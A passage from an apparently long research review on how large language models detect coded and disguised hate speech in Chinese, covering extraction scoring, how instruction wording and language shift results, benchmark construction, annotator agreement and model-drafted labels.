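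The hiring result is harder to compare with the others. To turn a stereotype into a decision, Zhou had to add details such as a role and qualifications. For 38 of the 58 resulting items, most raters judged that the item no longer expressed the original proposition. The near-zero figure therefore doesn't show that the models would be unbiased when hiring.

A question can also push most ratings to one end of the scale. Zhou (2026), in *Social Bias in Chinese Large Language Models under Social Media Expressions*, first asked models in a pilot how plausible various stereotypes were, and 80% of the ratings were 1 or 2. When the models were asked how many people hold each view, only 47% of the ratings were that low. Zhou suggests that safety training makes models reluctant to call a stereotype plausible. When nearly every rating is at the bottom of the scale, it is hard to measure differences between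 groups.

Even similar questions produced different ratings. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated 15 stereotypes in response to three separate questions, which asked how many people hold the view, how prevalent it is in public discussion and whether most people endorse it. The correlations between the ratings were only 0.18 to 0.47. Fifteen stereotypes and one model are too few for a precise estimate, but the three questions clearly weren't interchangeable.

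In the main experiment, six models estimated how many people hold a stereotype, given a formal version of it and a social media version with slang or emoji. Five of the six gave clearly lower estimates for the social media version, by 0.3 to 0.7 points. Sarcastic versions lowered most models' estimates further. As Zhou points out, a lower estimate is not evidence of less bias. The models may have treated informal writing as less credible, or recognised the hostility and answered more cautiously.

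### Explanations

Asking a model to explain a term is the most direct test of whether it knows the term, because it can't pick the meaning from a list or guess between two labels. But the explanation doesn't show how the model would label a post. GPT-5.5's explanation of "4000+" would have been enough for a human moderator, but an automatic filter that relied on the model's label would have let the curse through.

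In CIBuzzBench, a model graded the explanations, and its grades agreed fairly well with those people gave the same answers. The average weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements as worse than small ones, was 0.75. This makes the model's grades useful for comparing averages, but they can still be wrong for a particular answer.

Wang and colleagues asked for a concise description entirely in English, without Chinese characters, so a model could say that a term was a pun but couldn't write out the Chinese phrase behind it. It might lose points for vagueness even if it could identify the phrase. A refusal scored 0, the same as a completely irrelevant answer, so a 0 doesn't show whether the model couldn't interpret the term or refused to explain it.

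In one of the Danish patterns, the model gave its verdict first and then explained it. Compared with the plain yes-or-no question, recall on the smaller test set rose from 52% to 71% for Mistral and from 40% to 60% for Gemma, but fell from 45% to 36% for Llama and from 26% to 12% for Qwen. The explanation can't have improved the verdict, because it came afterwards. Asking for the reasoning first doesn't reliably help either, since it made models miss more of the disguised insults that Guo and colleagues collected from RedNote.

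### Extraction

In an extraction task, the model has to copy out the parts of a post that make it hateful. This is the most demanding format and the easiest to mistake for a measure of how much hate a model can recognise.

The main Chinese example is the four-part task in *STATE ToxiCN*. For each remark in a post, the model must give:

1. the target, meaning the words that name who or what the remark is about;
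2. the argument, meaning the words that say something about the target;
3. a label, hateful or non-hateful;
4. the kind of group attacked, such as race or region.

One post in the dataset says that it is Beijingers who spread the claim that Henan people steal manhole covers. The annotators labelled the remark hateful, with "Beijingers" as the target and the spreading of the claim as the argument. A model that thinks the post attacks people from Henan could still answer "hateful" to a yes-or-no question, but its mistake would show if it had to extract the target.

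Bai and colleagues score the answers in two ways. Exact matching requires the target and argument to match the annotators' versions character for character. Overlap matching accepts them if their similarity score is at least 0.5. In both cases the label and the group must also be right for the full task.

*SPAR-Hate* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the task, with a few worked examples in the prompt. The table shows F1 scores for 1,605 test posts as more parts must be right.

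| Parts that must be right | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, exact | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, overlap | GPT-5.4, exact | GPT-5.4, overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 54.9 | 65.7 | 52.9 | 65.0 |
| Argument | 18.6 | 60.5 | 17.1 | 60.3 |
| Target and argument | 14.4 | 41.0 | 12.4 | 42.2 |
| Target, argument and label | 11.3 | 32.5 | 9.5 | 31.5 |
| All four parts | 9.7 | 28.0 | 8.2 | 27.5 |

Exact-match scores for the full task are very low, mainly because the models start or stop the argument in a different place from the annotators. They usually find roughly the right words, so the F1 score for the argument is about 60 with overlap matching but less than 20 with exact matching. Most of the loss therefore has little to do with judging hate.

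The models seem to label remarks much more accurately once they have found the right words. When the label must also match, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's overlap score falls from 41.0 to 32.5 and GPT-5.4's from 42.2 to 31.5. This suggests that the models agree with the annotators' labels for roughly three-quarters or more of the matched remarks. That share may overstate their accuracy on all remarks, because the ones they fail to match may be harder to judge.

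Exact matching can be very strict. In an English example from Lyu and colleagues' tests, the annotators marked "dumb shit" as the argument in a tweet, and a model copied out "dumb shit that y'all be doing". The whole answer got no credit, although the target and label were right and the extra words would hardly matter to a moderator.

Chinese has no spaces between words, which makes the boundaries even less certain. Even trained annotators found them harder than the other parts, with a kappa of 0.61 for the argument, compared with 0.68 for whether a remark was hateful and 0.75 for the group.

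Older results also suggest that exact scores depend heavily on the annotators' conventions. DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, scored 11.5 on the full task in Bai and colleagues' tests, compared with 9.7 for its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-4o scored 9.0, compared with 8.2 for GPT-5.4. The prompts may have differed, so this doesn't show that the newer models are worse. But Llama 3 8B, a much smaller model, scored 24.3 after training on 6,424 of the annotated posts. It had probably learned where these annotators tend to begin and end a phrase, as well as something about recognising hate speech.

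Lyu and colleagues built a system to improve extraction. It splits a post into passages, asks a model to judge each one from the perspectives of a victim, a moderator and a cultural bystander, and then reconciles the answers. With GPT-5.4, this raised the exact score for the full task from 8.2 to 11.6, but the overlap score only from 27.5 to 29.1. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the exact score rose by about one point and the overlap score fell slightly. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from marking the boundaries of the extracted text more precisely.

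Each extra part required in the answer also gives the system another way to fail. When posts attacked people for both race and sex, the system's overlap score fell from 22 to 5 once it also had to name the groups. For posts that were only sexist, the score fell from 37 to 34.

The extracted answers did far better with human reviewers than under exact matching. In a blind check of 60 Chinese passages, one of the two reviewers accepted 72% of the system's final answers. No version of the system had an exact score above 14 when the target, argument and label all had to be right. The 72% is only a rough guide, because the passages were not a random sample and the reviewers disagreed about almost a fifth of the answers.

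## How do the wording and language of the instruction change the answer?

Changing the instruction can shift a model's score by tens of percentage points, even when the posts and the answer format stay the same. The exact wording can matter more than the language. Some models judge Chinese text better when the instruction is in Chinese, but others do equally well or slightly better when it is in English.

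### Chinese or English instructions

Yang and colleagues gave nine models the same Chinese posts, with instructions in Chinese and in English. All nine models caught more of the disguised toxic posts with Chinese instructions. The gain ranged from half a percentage point for GLM-4-Air to 28 points for GPT-4o, which caught 44% with English instructions and 73% with Chinese ones. On plain posts, GPT-4o gained only 4 points, and two of the nine models did slightly better with English instructions.

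Yang and colleagues conclude that models work better when the instruction is in the same language as the post. But detection rates would also rise if the models just flagged more posts of every kind, including harmless ones. The published F1 scores can't show whether this happened because they are inconsistent with the paper's other results. With Chinese instructions, GPT-4o-mini caught 86% of the plain toxic posts and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the harmless ones. Those rates should give an F1 of about 91, but the published figure is 60.

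Three of the models also received a shorter and a more detailed version of each instruction. The table shows the share of disguised toxic posts that each model caught, averaged over the eight kinds of disguise.

| Model | Chinese, standard | Chinese, short | Chinese, detailed | English, standard | English, short | English, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 86% | 45% | 62% | 69% | 65% | 66% |
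| Qwen2.5 7B | 70% | 69% | 53% | 60% | 61% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 57% | 40% | 55% | 54% | 46% |

Chinese instructions did better in six of the nine comparisons and English ones in three. Shortening the Chinese instruction lowered Qwen-turbo's score by 40 points, while switching the standard instruction to English lowered it by 16. The short English instruction covers "toxic or offensive meaning" and the short Chinese one covers only toxicity, which may be why Qwen-turbo caught more with the English version.

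CIBuzzBench offers a cleaner comparison because Wang and colleagues kept the task and the Chinese terms the same and asked for the English labels "harmful" and "non-harmful" in both cases. The benchmark also includes harmless terms, so its scores show whether a model got better at distinguishing harmful terms from harmless ones or only changed how often it flags terms. In the table, the numbers in brackets are the flagged terms that were harmful. The counts follow from the published F1 scores, assuming every answer was valid.

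| Model | Harmful-class F1, English | Harmful-class F1, Chinese | Terms flagged, English | Terms flagged, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 52.9 | 62.4 | 345 (204) | 346 (241) |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 53.9 | 58.0 | 259 (185) | 307 (213) |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.7 | 62.3 | 614 (316) | 571 (311) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.5 | 48.6 | 329 (187) | 363 (192) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.2 | 65.0 | 383 (268) | 355 (254) |
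| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 58.9 | 56.5 | 574 (295) | 419 (239) |

GLM-5.2 flagged almost the same number of terms with instructions in either language, but 37 more of its flags were correct when the instructions were in Chinese. Human ratings of its explanations also rose, from 3.0 to 3.6 out of 5. Chinese instructions apparently helped it work out what the terms mean.

Switching the instructions from English to Chinese mainly made DeepSeek-V4-Pro flag fewer terms. It wrongly flagged 99 fewer harmless terms but missed 56 more harmful ones. Its recall fell from 69% to 56%, though its F1 fell by only 2.4 points. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 34 more terms with Chinese instructions, only 5 of them harmful. Its F1 fell by 0.9 points, which is too little to show that it performs better with English instructions.

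Across the six models, Chinese instructions raised the average F1 by 1.8 points. Without GLM-5.2, the gain would be 0.2.

By contrast, *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models* (Xu and Hu, 2026) found that two models detected less stigma in Chinese than in English. Xu and Hu asked GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B whether conversations with a chatbot contained stigmatising remarks about mental illness. GPT-4o caught 47% of the stigmatising conversations in English and 43% in Chinese, while Qwen3-32B caught 55% and 44%. Their flags were about equally reliable in both languages, with precision of about 93% or 94%.

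Xu and Hu also found that both models gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese on most of the study's attitude questionnaires. They suggest that Chinese training text carries different social attitudes to mental illness. A model that has learned more stigma may well be less likely to recognise it in a conversation, but the experiment doesn't show that one result causes the other.

### What could reconcile these results

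The age of the models can't explain the whole disagreement, because GPT-4o gained more than any other model from Chinese instructions in Yang and colleagues' tests but did worse in Chinese in Xu and Hu's.

Yang and colleagues always used the original Chinese posts and varied only the instruction. Xu and Hu started from English conversations and translated both the conversation and the instruction, so their Chinese results combine the effect of the instruction with the effect of a translated text. A second translation method gave broadly similar results, so one bad translation is unlikely to explain them, but any translation can lose cues that an English speaker would notice.

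GPT-4o therefore did better each time in the language the material was originally written in. That fits the idea that the instruction should be in the same language as the text, but other evidence doesn't. *Cultural (In)Competence* (2026) tested whether models recognise stereotypes from particular cultures. A Chinese prompt raised a Mistral model's score on Chinese stereotypes from 0.428 to 0.497, but all four models tested recognised American stereotypes better with Dutch prompts than with English ones. The researchers suggest that most safety training is in English, so a prompt in another language triggers less of the caution that interferes with detection.

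This explanation might also apply to some Chinese results, but it can't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro flagged fewer terms with Chinese instructions. The effect seems to depend on the model. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) reports the same for hateful memes, which combine pictures and text. Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well with English and native-language prompts. Native-language prompts greatly helped one older model, InstructBLIP, and badly hurt a Chinese version of another, CogVLM2. They also tended to make models flag aggressive words or slang in harmless or sarcastic memes.

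To separate these effects, researchers would need to pair original posts in each language with instructions in both languages. None of these studies did that for coded hate.

### How a vague instruction leaves the threshold to the model

A prompt that asks only whether a post is toxic doesn't specify whether to count an insult aimed at one person, or a post that quotes a slur to condemn it. It also doesn't specify how the model should answer when a post seems to have a hidden meaning that the model can't identify. The model gives whichever answer its training has made most likely, so its training in effect sets the threshold for calling a post toxic.

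Suppose a model gives three posts a 90%, 60% and 40% probability of being hateful and flags anything above 50%, so it flags the first two. A stricter definition of hate speech in the prompt might lower the probabilities to 80%, 45% and 25%. The order of the posts stays the same, but the model now flags only the first. A looser definition could push all three above 50%.

Two models can also have different thresholds for flagging a post as hateful under the same instructions. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models from Google's Gemma 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen 3 family on 13,320 English posts, half of them hateful. Among posts about LGBT+ people, Qwen3 32B flagged 93% of the hateful ones and Qwen3 14B flagged 70%. But Qwen3 32B also flagged about 62% of the harmless ones, compared with about 30% for Qwen3 14B.

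Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 14B were almost equally good at ranking posts. Given a random hateful post and a random harmless one, the 32B model gives the hateful post the higher probability of being hateful 77% of the time, and the 14B model 75% of the time. Most of the 23-point gap in recall therefore comes from the models' different thresholds for calling a post hateful.

An instruction can also define harm differently from the annotators. CIBuzzBench's annotators counted only attacks as harmful, but the instruction for the models adds "otherwise unsafe usage". A model following that wording could reasonably flag a sexual euphemism or a term for self-harm and be marked wrong. This may explain some of the 298 terms labelled harmless that GPT-5.5 flagged with English instructions.

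The standard instruction from Yang and colleagues has a similar problem with disguised posts, because it requires an answer of 0 when a sentence is unclear and contains no insult or discrimination. A model that detects gibberish in place of an insult but can't decode it is following the instruction when it answers 0. Telling models to mark such posts as uncertain would show how often this happens.

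### Definitions and policy wording

One remedy is to define the categories in the prompt, preferably both hate speech and non-hate speech. *Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that defining hate speech barely changed the F1 score of Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, but defining non-hate speech as well raised it by about 7% on average. A definition of hate speech alone does not specify which unpleasant posts are acceptable.

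Platforms have longer rules than this, and some now put them directly into the prompt instead of using them to train human annotators and then a classifier. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García et al., 2025) studied the effect of rewording such a policy without changing its content. It used 2,115 requests that people had typed to create playlists on a music platform. GPT-4o-mini sorted the requests into categories such as hate, self-harm and "not violating".

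The researchers rewrote the policy with different punctuation, in shorter or longer sentences, with headings and bullet points, and in a style meant for human annotators. Accuracy was highest with headings and bullet points and lowest with longer sentences. It also changed when they kept the wording and only switched from plain text to the data formats XML, YAML or JSON.

The repunctuated and concise versions had almost identical accuracy, at 78.9% and 79.0%, but the model sorted some requests differently under the two versions, and its accuracy for individual categories differed. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Two prompts with 79% accuracy could in principle disagree on up to 42% of the items, if their errors never overlapped. A change in punctuation could therefore affect whether a user's post is removed, even if average accuracy barely changes. Palla and colleagues don't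 report how many requests changed category.

Another experiment added facts and examples to the policy step by step. Average accuracy rose as the policy became more detailed, though not equally for every category. This is consistent with the poor result for the wordy version, which used more words to say the same thing. The model seems to do better with more information about what violates the policy and worse with padding.

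The study used one model from 2024 and didn't look at Chinese or at coded hate in particular. Newer models may be less sensitive to layout. Unstated rules are likely to remain a problem for longer, since even a model that understands its instructions perfectly can't follow a rule they leave out.

### Adding the six code types

Adding information to the prompt doesn't always help. Wei and colleagues added their six code types, such as irony, pun and abbreviation, to a prompt that asked whether a post was implicit hate speech or neutral. They tested seven versions, using the names of the types, explanations from Wikipedia and sample posts, alone and in every combination. The table compares the F1 without code types with the range across the seven versions.

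| Model | ToxiCN (Chinese), without | ToxiCN, with | Latent Hatred (English), without | Latent Hatred, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 66 | 62–65 | 33 | 32–43 |
| Llama 2 7B | 60 | 44–59 | 10 | 17–38 |
| Baichuan2 13B | 26 | 11–30 | 39 | 35–42 |

On the Chinese posts, both Llama models did worse with all seven versions, while Baichuan2 did better with two. The same information helped more often in English, especially for Llama 2 7B, although that model started from a very low score.

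Wei and colleagues suggest that too much information about codes leads to overcorrection, in which a model labels neutral posts as hateful because they mention a sensitive group or contain slang. Their instruction may contribute to this, because it describes the code types as strategies "extracted from implicit hate speech", although they also appear in many harmless posts. But they don't report precision and recall, so the lower scores could also come from the model missing hateful posts. Since flagging every ToxiCN post gives an F1 of 67, Llama 2 13B could lose points simply by flagging fewer posts.

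According to the paper's abstract, code types improve detection in both languages. For Chinese, the evidence comes mainly from a classifier the researchers trained, not from prompting. With Llama 2 13B, adding code types raised the classifier's F1 on ToxiCN from 77 to as much as 81. The researchers tried 21 ways of adding them, so the best result probably overstates the benefit. All three models are old and small, and a current model might make better use of the code types.

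### Worked examples

Few-shot prompts can show a model what kind of answer the researchers want. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro two examples for each task and tested the models on 600 other terms. The table shows the average human rating of their explanations and the macro F1 for labelling harm.

| Model and instruction language | Explanation, no examples | Explanation, two examples | Harm label, no examples | Harm label, two examples |
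|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, English | 3.13 | 4.02 | 78.83 | 79.78 |
| GPT-5.5, Chinese | 3.03 | 4.01 | 77.20 | 78.47 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, English | 4.10 | 4.21 | 84.13 | 84.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Chinese | 3.70 | 4.17 | 84.98 | 84.78 |

People rated GPT-5.5's explanations almost one point higher when the prompt included two examples. Two examples can't supply the meanings of 600 unrelated terms, so the model had presumably already learned more about them than its answers without examples showed. The examples may have made clear how specific an explanation should be.

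However, the gain may be smaller than it looks. The model judge gave GPT-5.5's explanations under the English instruction an average score of 3.69 without examples and 3.76 with them. The comparison is rough because the first average covers the whole benchmark and the second covers only a sample of the answers about the 600 test terms, but an improvement of 0.9 points would probably have produced a larger difference.

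Harm labelling hardly improved, and a change of about one point on 600 terms could easily be due to chance. Two examples give a model little guidance on where to draw the line among hundreds of borderline terms. The harmful-class scores add little evidence because at least one published figure must be wrong. For GPT-5.5 with examples and Chinese instructions, the two published F1 scores imply an F1 for harmless terms above the maximum of 100.

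The choice of examples can matter more than the number. The detailed instruction that Yang and colleagues tried includes eight labelled sentences, and every toxic one is openly abusive, such as "These people are trash". GPT-4o-mini caught 40% of disguised posts with this instruction in Chinese, and 67% with the standard one. The examples may have made the model less likely to flag posts that weren't openly abusive.

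When the researchers instead added ten examples of each kind of disguise, with short explanations, GPT-4o-mini's detection rate rose from 59% to 87% for split characters and from 51% to 92% for pinyin initials. DeepSeek-V3 improved by similar or larger amounts. Neither model flagged many more ordinary harmless posts. But when the researchers checked whether the models had understood the disguises, they found misreadings in 30% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and the disguise. The models may partly have learned to treat odd spelling as a sign of abuse. The test can't rule this out because it didn't include harmless posts with altered spelling.

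### Personas and small rewordings

A prompt can also ask the model to answer as a particular kind of person. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) tested personas based on Myers-Briggs personality types on four small models, in English. It used fixed prompts, so it is hard to tell the effect of a persona from the effect of the words that describe it.

Debevc and colleagues gave eight models either a political persona, such as libertarian left or authoritarian right, or no persona. They also used ten phrasings of the instruction, short and long descriptions of each persona, and several introductory notes. For each model and persona, they drew 300 combinations so that every option appeared about equally often. They recorded P(Hate), the probability that the model assigned to the answer "hate".

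Their method rests on a standard rule for splitting up variance:

total variance = average variance within each prompt + variance between the prompts' averages

The variation within each prompt, called "intrinsic blur", comes from the model's uncertainty. If a model gives a post a probability p of being hateful, the variance of a yes-or-no answer is p(1 − p). The standard deviation is therefore 0.5 when p is 50% and about 0.1 when p is 99%. The variation between prompts measures how far each change to the prompt moves the average P(Hate).

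| Source of variation | Standard deviation of P(Hate) |
|---|---|
| The model's own uncertainty | 0.20–0.37 |
| Phrasing of the instruction, Gemma 3 1B | 0.22 |
| Phrasing of the instruction, the other seven models | 0.06–0.10 |
| Political persona, its wording, or the introductory note | 0.02–0.14 each |

Uncertainty about the posts was the largest source of variation, making up about three-quarters of the total variance for Gemma 3 27B. Phrasing had a large effect only on Gemma 3 1B, where it made up about a quarter of the variance. Personas that shifted the models' answers to a political questionnaire by several points on a 20-point scale had only a modest effect on hate speech detection.

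The method can miss changes to individual posts because it averages P(Hate) over the test set. If one phrasing raises the probability for half the posts and lowers it by the same amount for the other half, the average stays the same, although many labels may change. A typical shift of 0.08 can move a post from 54% to 46% and flip its label. Coded posts are likely to lie near the cut-off more often than open abuse, so they may be more sensitive to rewording than these figures suggest. The study didn't separate coded posts from open abuse, and it covered only English and open models with up to 32 billion parameters.

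### How to report results over several prompts

A single prompt can give the wrong ranking of models. In the wording test, Qwen-turbo caught more disguised posts than the other two models with the standard Chinese instruction from Yang and colleagues, but fewer than either with the short Chinese one. Over all six instructions, Qwen-turbo averaged 65% (range 45% to 86%), Qwen2.5 7B 59% (42% to 70%) and GPT-4o-mini 53% (40% to 67%). These ranges overlap so much that the test is weak evidence of which model is best.

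Researchers should write several reasonable prompts before they see any results and give all of them to every model. The prompts should express the same definition in different words, and in both languages if the study is testing the effect of instruction language. A prompt with a different definition changes the task, so it belongs in a separate comparison. Native speakers should check that translated prompts are as strict as the originals, because a literal translation may not be.

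The report should then give the average and the range for both recall and the share of harmless posts flagged. If both rise, the prompt has probably lowered the model's threshold for flagging a post. If only recall rises, the model has got better at telling hateful posts from harmless ones. It also helps to report the share of posts whose label changes from one prompt to another, because Palla and colleagues found that equally accurate prompts can produce different labels for the same posts. Running the same prompt several times shows how much of that variation is random.

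Anyone who wants to use only the best prompt should choose it using posts that are not in the test set. Otherwise, part of its lead over the other prompts may be due to chance.

Testing every combination soon requires too many prompts. Debevc and colleagues' hate speech test has 6,000 possible combinations for each model, counting the ten target groups but not the choice of persona. Their sample of 300 used each of the ten phrasings about 30 times, which is enough to estimate each phrasing's average effect but not how every phrasing interacts with the other options. A smaller study could use the same sampling approach with a few dozen prompts.

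Platforms need similar records once a model is in use. Palla and colleagues recommend a "prompt genealogy", a log of every change to the prompt and the reason for it. Without one, a platform that sees a sudden rise in flagged posts can't easily tell whether users have become more hostile or someone has reworded the policy.

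## How does the way a test is built change the score?

The same model can score well on one benchmark and poorly on another because the researchers chose, labelled and mixed the items differently. The proportion of hateful posts has the largest effect on precision, which is the share of flagged posts that are hateful. If a detector's precision is 92% when half the posts are hateful, it may be only 11% when 1% are. Uncertain labels matter most when two models have similar scores.

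### Where the items come from

Researchers rarely test models on random posts, because hardly any would be hateful. Instead, they collect posts from places where hate is common and then remove those that don't suit the task.

For STATE ToxiCN, Bai and colleagues started with the 12,011 posts in ToxiCN. A program removed very short and very long posts, and annotators then proposed deleting those with no identifiable target, such as "Want to see the snow in Northeast China." This left 8,029 posts. Hateful posts fell by 12%, from 5,645 to 4,942, while non-hateful posts fell by about half, from 6,366 to 3,087. The hateful share rose from 47% to 62%, though new labels may account for some of the change. Many of the deleted posts were presumably easy to recognise as harmless, so a model has fewer easy points to gain but also fewer chances to wrongly flag a harmless post.

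Selecting posts by known coded terms can make a test easier. Bai and colleagues prompted six models to find a target, an argument and the right label. Four of the models did better on the 502 test posts that contained a coded term than on the full test set. With overlap matching, DeepSeek-V3's F1 was 42 on those posts and 37 on the full set. Bai and colleagues suggest that the coded term is often the target itself, and that these posts tend to be more openly hostile than hateful posts without a coded term.

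Wang and colleagues included a slang term in CIBuzzBench only if an online encyclopedia explained it clearly. *Are Large Language Models Chronically Online Surfers?* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier collection, CHIME, which includes only the 1,458 expressions that at least one of five annotators recognised. Both rules make sense because researchers need to know the right answer, but the rules exclude the obscure and disputed terms that moderators also have to judge. Disguising posts with a program creates a different problem, because people may not write that way.

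### How far annotators agree

Three annotators labelled a sample of CIBuzzBench terms for harm with a kappa of 0.69. For hatefulness in STATE ToxiCN, kappa was 0.68. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Half of the 400 terms in the CIBuzzBench sample were harmful, so chance agreement was about 50%. A kappa of 0.69 therefore means that any two trained annotators agreed on about 85% of the terms and disagreed on about one in seven. In STATE ToxiCN, where 64% of the labelled remarks are hateful, chance agreement was about 54%, and the annotators' actual agreement again works out to about 85%.

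Kappa also depends on how common each label is. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from veterinary medicine. Two examiners agreed on the left eyes of 53 of 60 dogs (88%), but their kappa was 0.18. They had passed nearly every eye, so they would have agreed on most by chance. When the researchers altered the data so that about half the eyes passed, the same 53 agreements gave a kappa of 0.77. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes the same effect for kappa with three or more annotators.

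The CIBuzzBench sample was balanced, but only 14.2% of the terms in the full benchmark are harmful. The agreement seen in the sample would result if each annotator independently mislabelled about 8% of harmful terms and about 8% of harmless ones. At those error rates, the annotators' kappa on the full benchmark would be about 0.52, and a single annotator's harmful-class F1 would be about 76. These estimates are rough because people probably mislabel one kind of term more often than the other. But 76 is a more realistic target than 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 66 with English instructions.

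The final labels should be more reliable than one person's judgement, though voting doesn't make borderline cases any clearer. The CIBuzzBench team discussed difficult terms and voted on them. In STATE ToxiCN, at least two annotators labelled each post, and experts settled disputes.

A few doubtful labels can reverse a close ranking. With English instructions, GPT-5.5 had a harmful-class F1 of 61 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 59. GPT-5.5 caught at least 21 harmful terms that DeepSeek-V4-Pro missed. If the annotators had labelled ten of those terms harmless, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have scored higher. That is the worst case, since doubtful labels won't usually all favour the same model. Still, a two-point gap is best treated as a tie. The gap between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, at 66 and 49, is much too large for doubtful labels to explain.

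Adding more annotators wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) studied HateXplain, an English dataset in which annotators highlighted the words behind their decisions. On posts that some annotators called hateful and others merely offensive, 73% of the pairs who disagreed had highlighted substantially the same words. These pairs apparently noticed the same evidence but had different thresholds for calling it hateful. A model that disagrees with the majority may also interpret the post correctly but apply a different threshold.

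### When a model drafts the labels

GPT-5.5 drafted the labels, English explanations and multiple-choice options for CIBuzzBench, and was then one of the six models tested on it. Wang and colleagues describe GPT-5.5 as a productivity tool and say that people made the final decisions. One graduate student reviewed the drafts for each task and rejected poor ones, and a seven-member team confirmed the rest.

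A model can score higher when the people who label the test have seen its suggestions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowdworkers label themes in recorded conversations. For the conversations about health and vaccines in New York, five people labelled each excerpt and the majority decided. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions, and 79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases, so the score rose because people's labels had moved towards the model's.

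The suggestions also made the annotators agree with one another more. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators agreed with rose from 8% when they hadn't seen the labels to 38% when the labels were already highlighted on the screen. High agreement among people who check the same suggested labels is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right.

CIBuzzBench has better safeguards than that experiment. Its reviewers were trained students who knew Chinese internet slang, and they could check the labels against a written explanation of each term. GPT-5.5 also had this explanation when it drafted the labels but received only the term in the test, so the test didn't simply compare its answers with labels it had drafted from the same information. The three annotators who relabelled the 400 terms did not see the final labels.

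Wang and colleagues report how often people independently chose the official answer in the multiple-choice task, but for harm they report only how much the three annotators agreed with one another. It is therefore unclear how often the annotators would have overturned a label GPT-5.5 had drafted.

If GPT-5.5 had an advantage, it was too small to put it first in any task. Traces of its drafts may still remain in the reference explanations. On two of the three automatic measures of similarity to these references, GPT-5.5's explanations scored highest in both instruction languages, although people ranked them third and fourth for accuracy. On the third measure, Qwen3.7-Max scored higher. The effect on the main results is probably small, because the human graders and the model judge scored meaning rather than wording.

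Drafted labels could also help GPT-5.5's competitors. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B scored 44 against people's unaided labels but 62 against GPT-4's. Models can agree with each other on labels that people wouldn't choose, so a draft from one model may raise the scores of others. Researchers could test this by asking people to label a few hundred terms without a draft, then scoring every model against both sets of labels.

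### Whose definition counts

A model may be marked wrong because its definition of hate speech differs from the test's. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) looked for such cases in HateCheck, the set of English test sentences. They tested four models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. All four scored above 95% on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on hateful sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones.

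All four models misjudged the same 26 sentences. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about three. Of the 26, 24 attacked an individual or a target that HateCheck doesn't count as protected, as in "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels such abuse non-hateful, but the models called it hate speech, so they seem to apply a broader definition than the test uses.

Chinese benchmarks differ in how they label attacks on individuals. STATE ToxiCN labels an insult to one person non-hate, while CIBuzzBench counts a term that attacks an individual as harmful. A model that applies a broad definition of abuse would therefore lose points on the first and gain them on the second.

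Wang and Song added the test's definition to the prompt, but only for the 421 sentence templates that HateCheck fills with each of seven group names. These templates don't include the insults to individuals, so the experiment doesn't show whether a definition would correct the errors on those insults.

The definition helped little with the sentences they did test. Without it, Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than identical sentences about other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike but called the same sentence about trans people hate speech. With the definition, which explicitly lists sex, the gap fell only to 6.7 points, a change small enough to be due to chance.

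The definition doesn't mention immigration status, although HateCheck includes attacks on immigrants. When the prompt included the definition, Hy4 Preview's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Its explanations mentioned that immigrants were not on the list. Its score fell because it followed the definition's wording, which didn't match the labels.

The choice of sentences can also make a model look biased. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people, and no more than 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of the 13 errors on sentences about Black people involved people using a slur for their own group in a friendly way, and HateCheck includes such sentences for only some groups. On sentences that were identical for every group, the excess for Black people fell to 3.6 percentage points.

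### A term without its post

CIBuzzBench has models judge whether a term is harmful without showing them how anyone used it. Its annotators had an explanation of the meaning they were judging, but the models had to infer which meaning that was. A model can therefore answer wrongly either because it doesn't recognise the hostile use or because it treats another use as more common.

One term in the multiple-choice task is "diy", which CIBuzzBench lists as a euphemism for masturbation. With Chinese instructions, four of the six models chose "do it yourself", which doesn't match the listed meaning but would be correct for most posts that contain the term. "Little fairy" presents the same difficulty for harm labels. Wang and colleagues warn against treating their labels as moderation decisions without context.

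Real posts help models work out what a term means, but perhaps less than sentences written to illustrate it, because ordinary users write for people who already know the term. Huang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Understand Internet Buzzwords Through User-Generated Content*, collected 1,127 Chinese buzzwords with about 31 posts for each from RedNote and Weibo. GPT-4o's definitions scored 2.05 out of 5 for accuracy when it had only the term and 2.50 when it also had posts. The best existing prompting method raised the score to 2.95.

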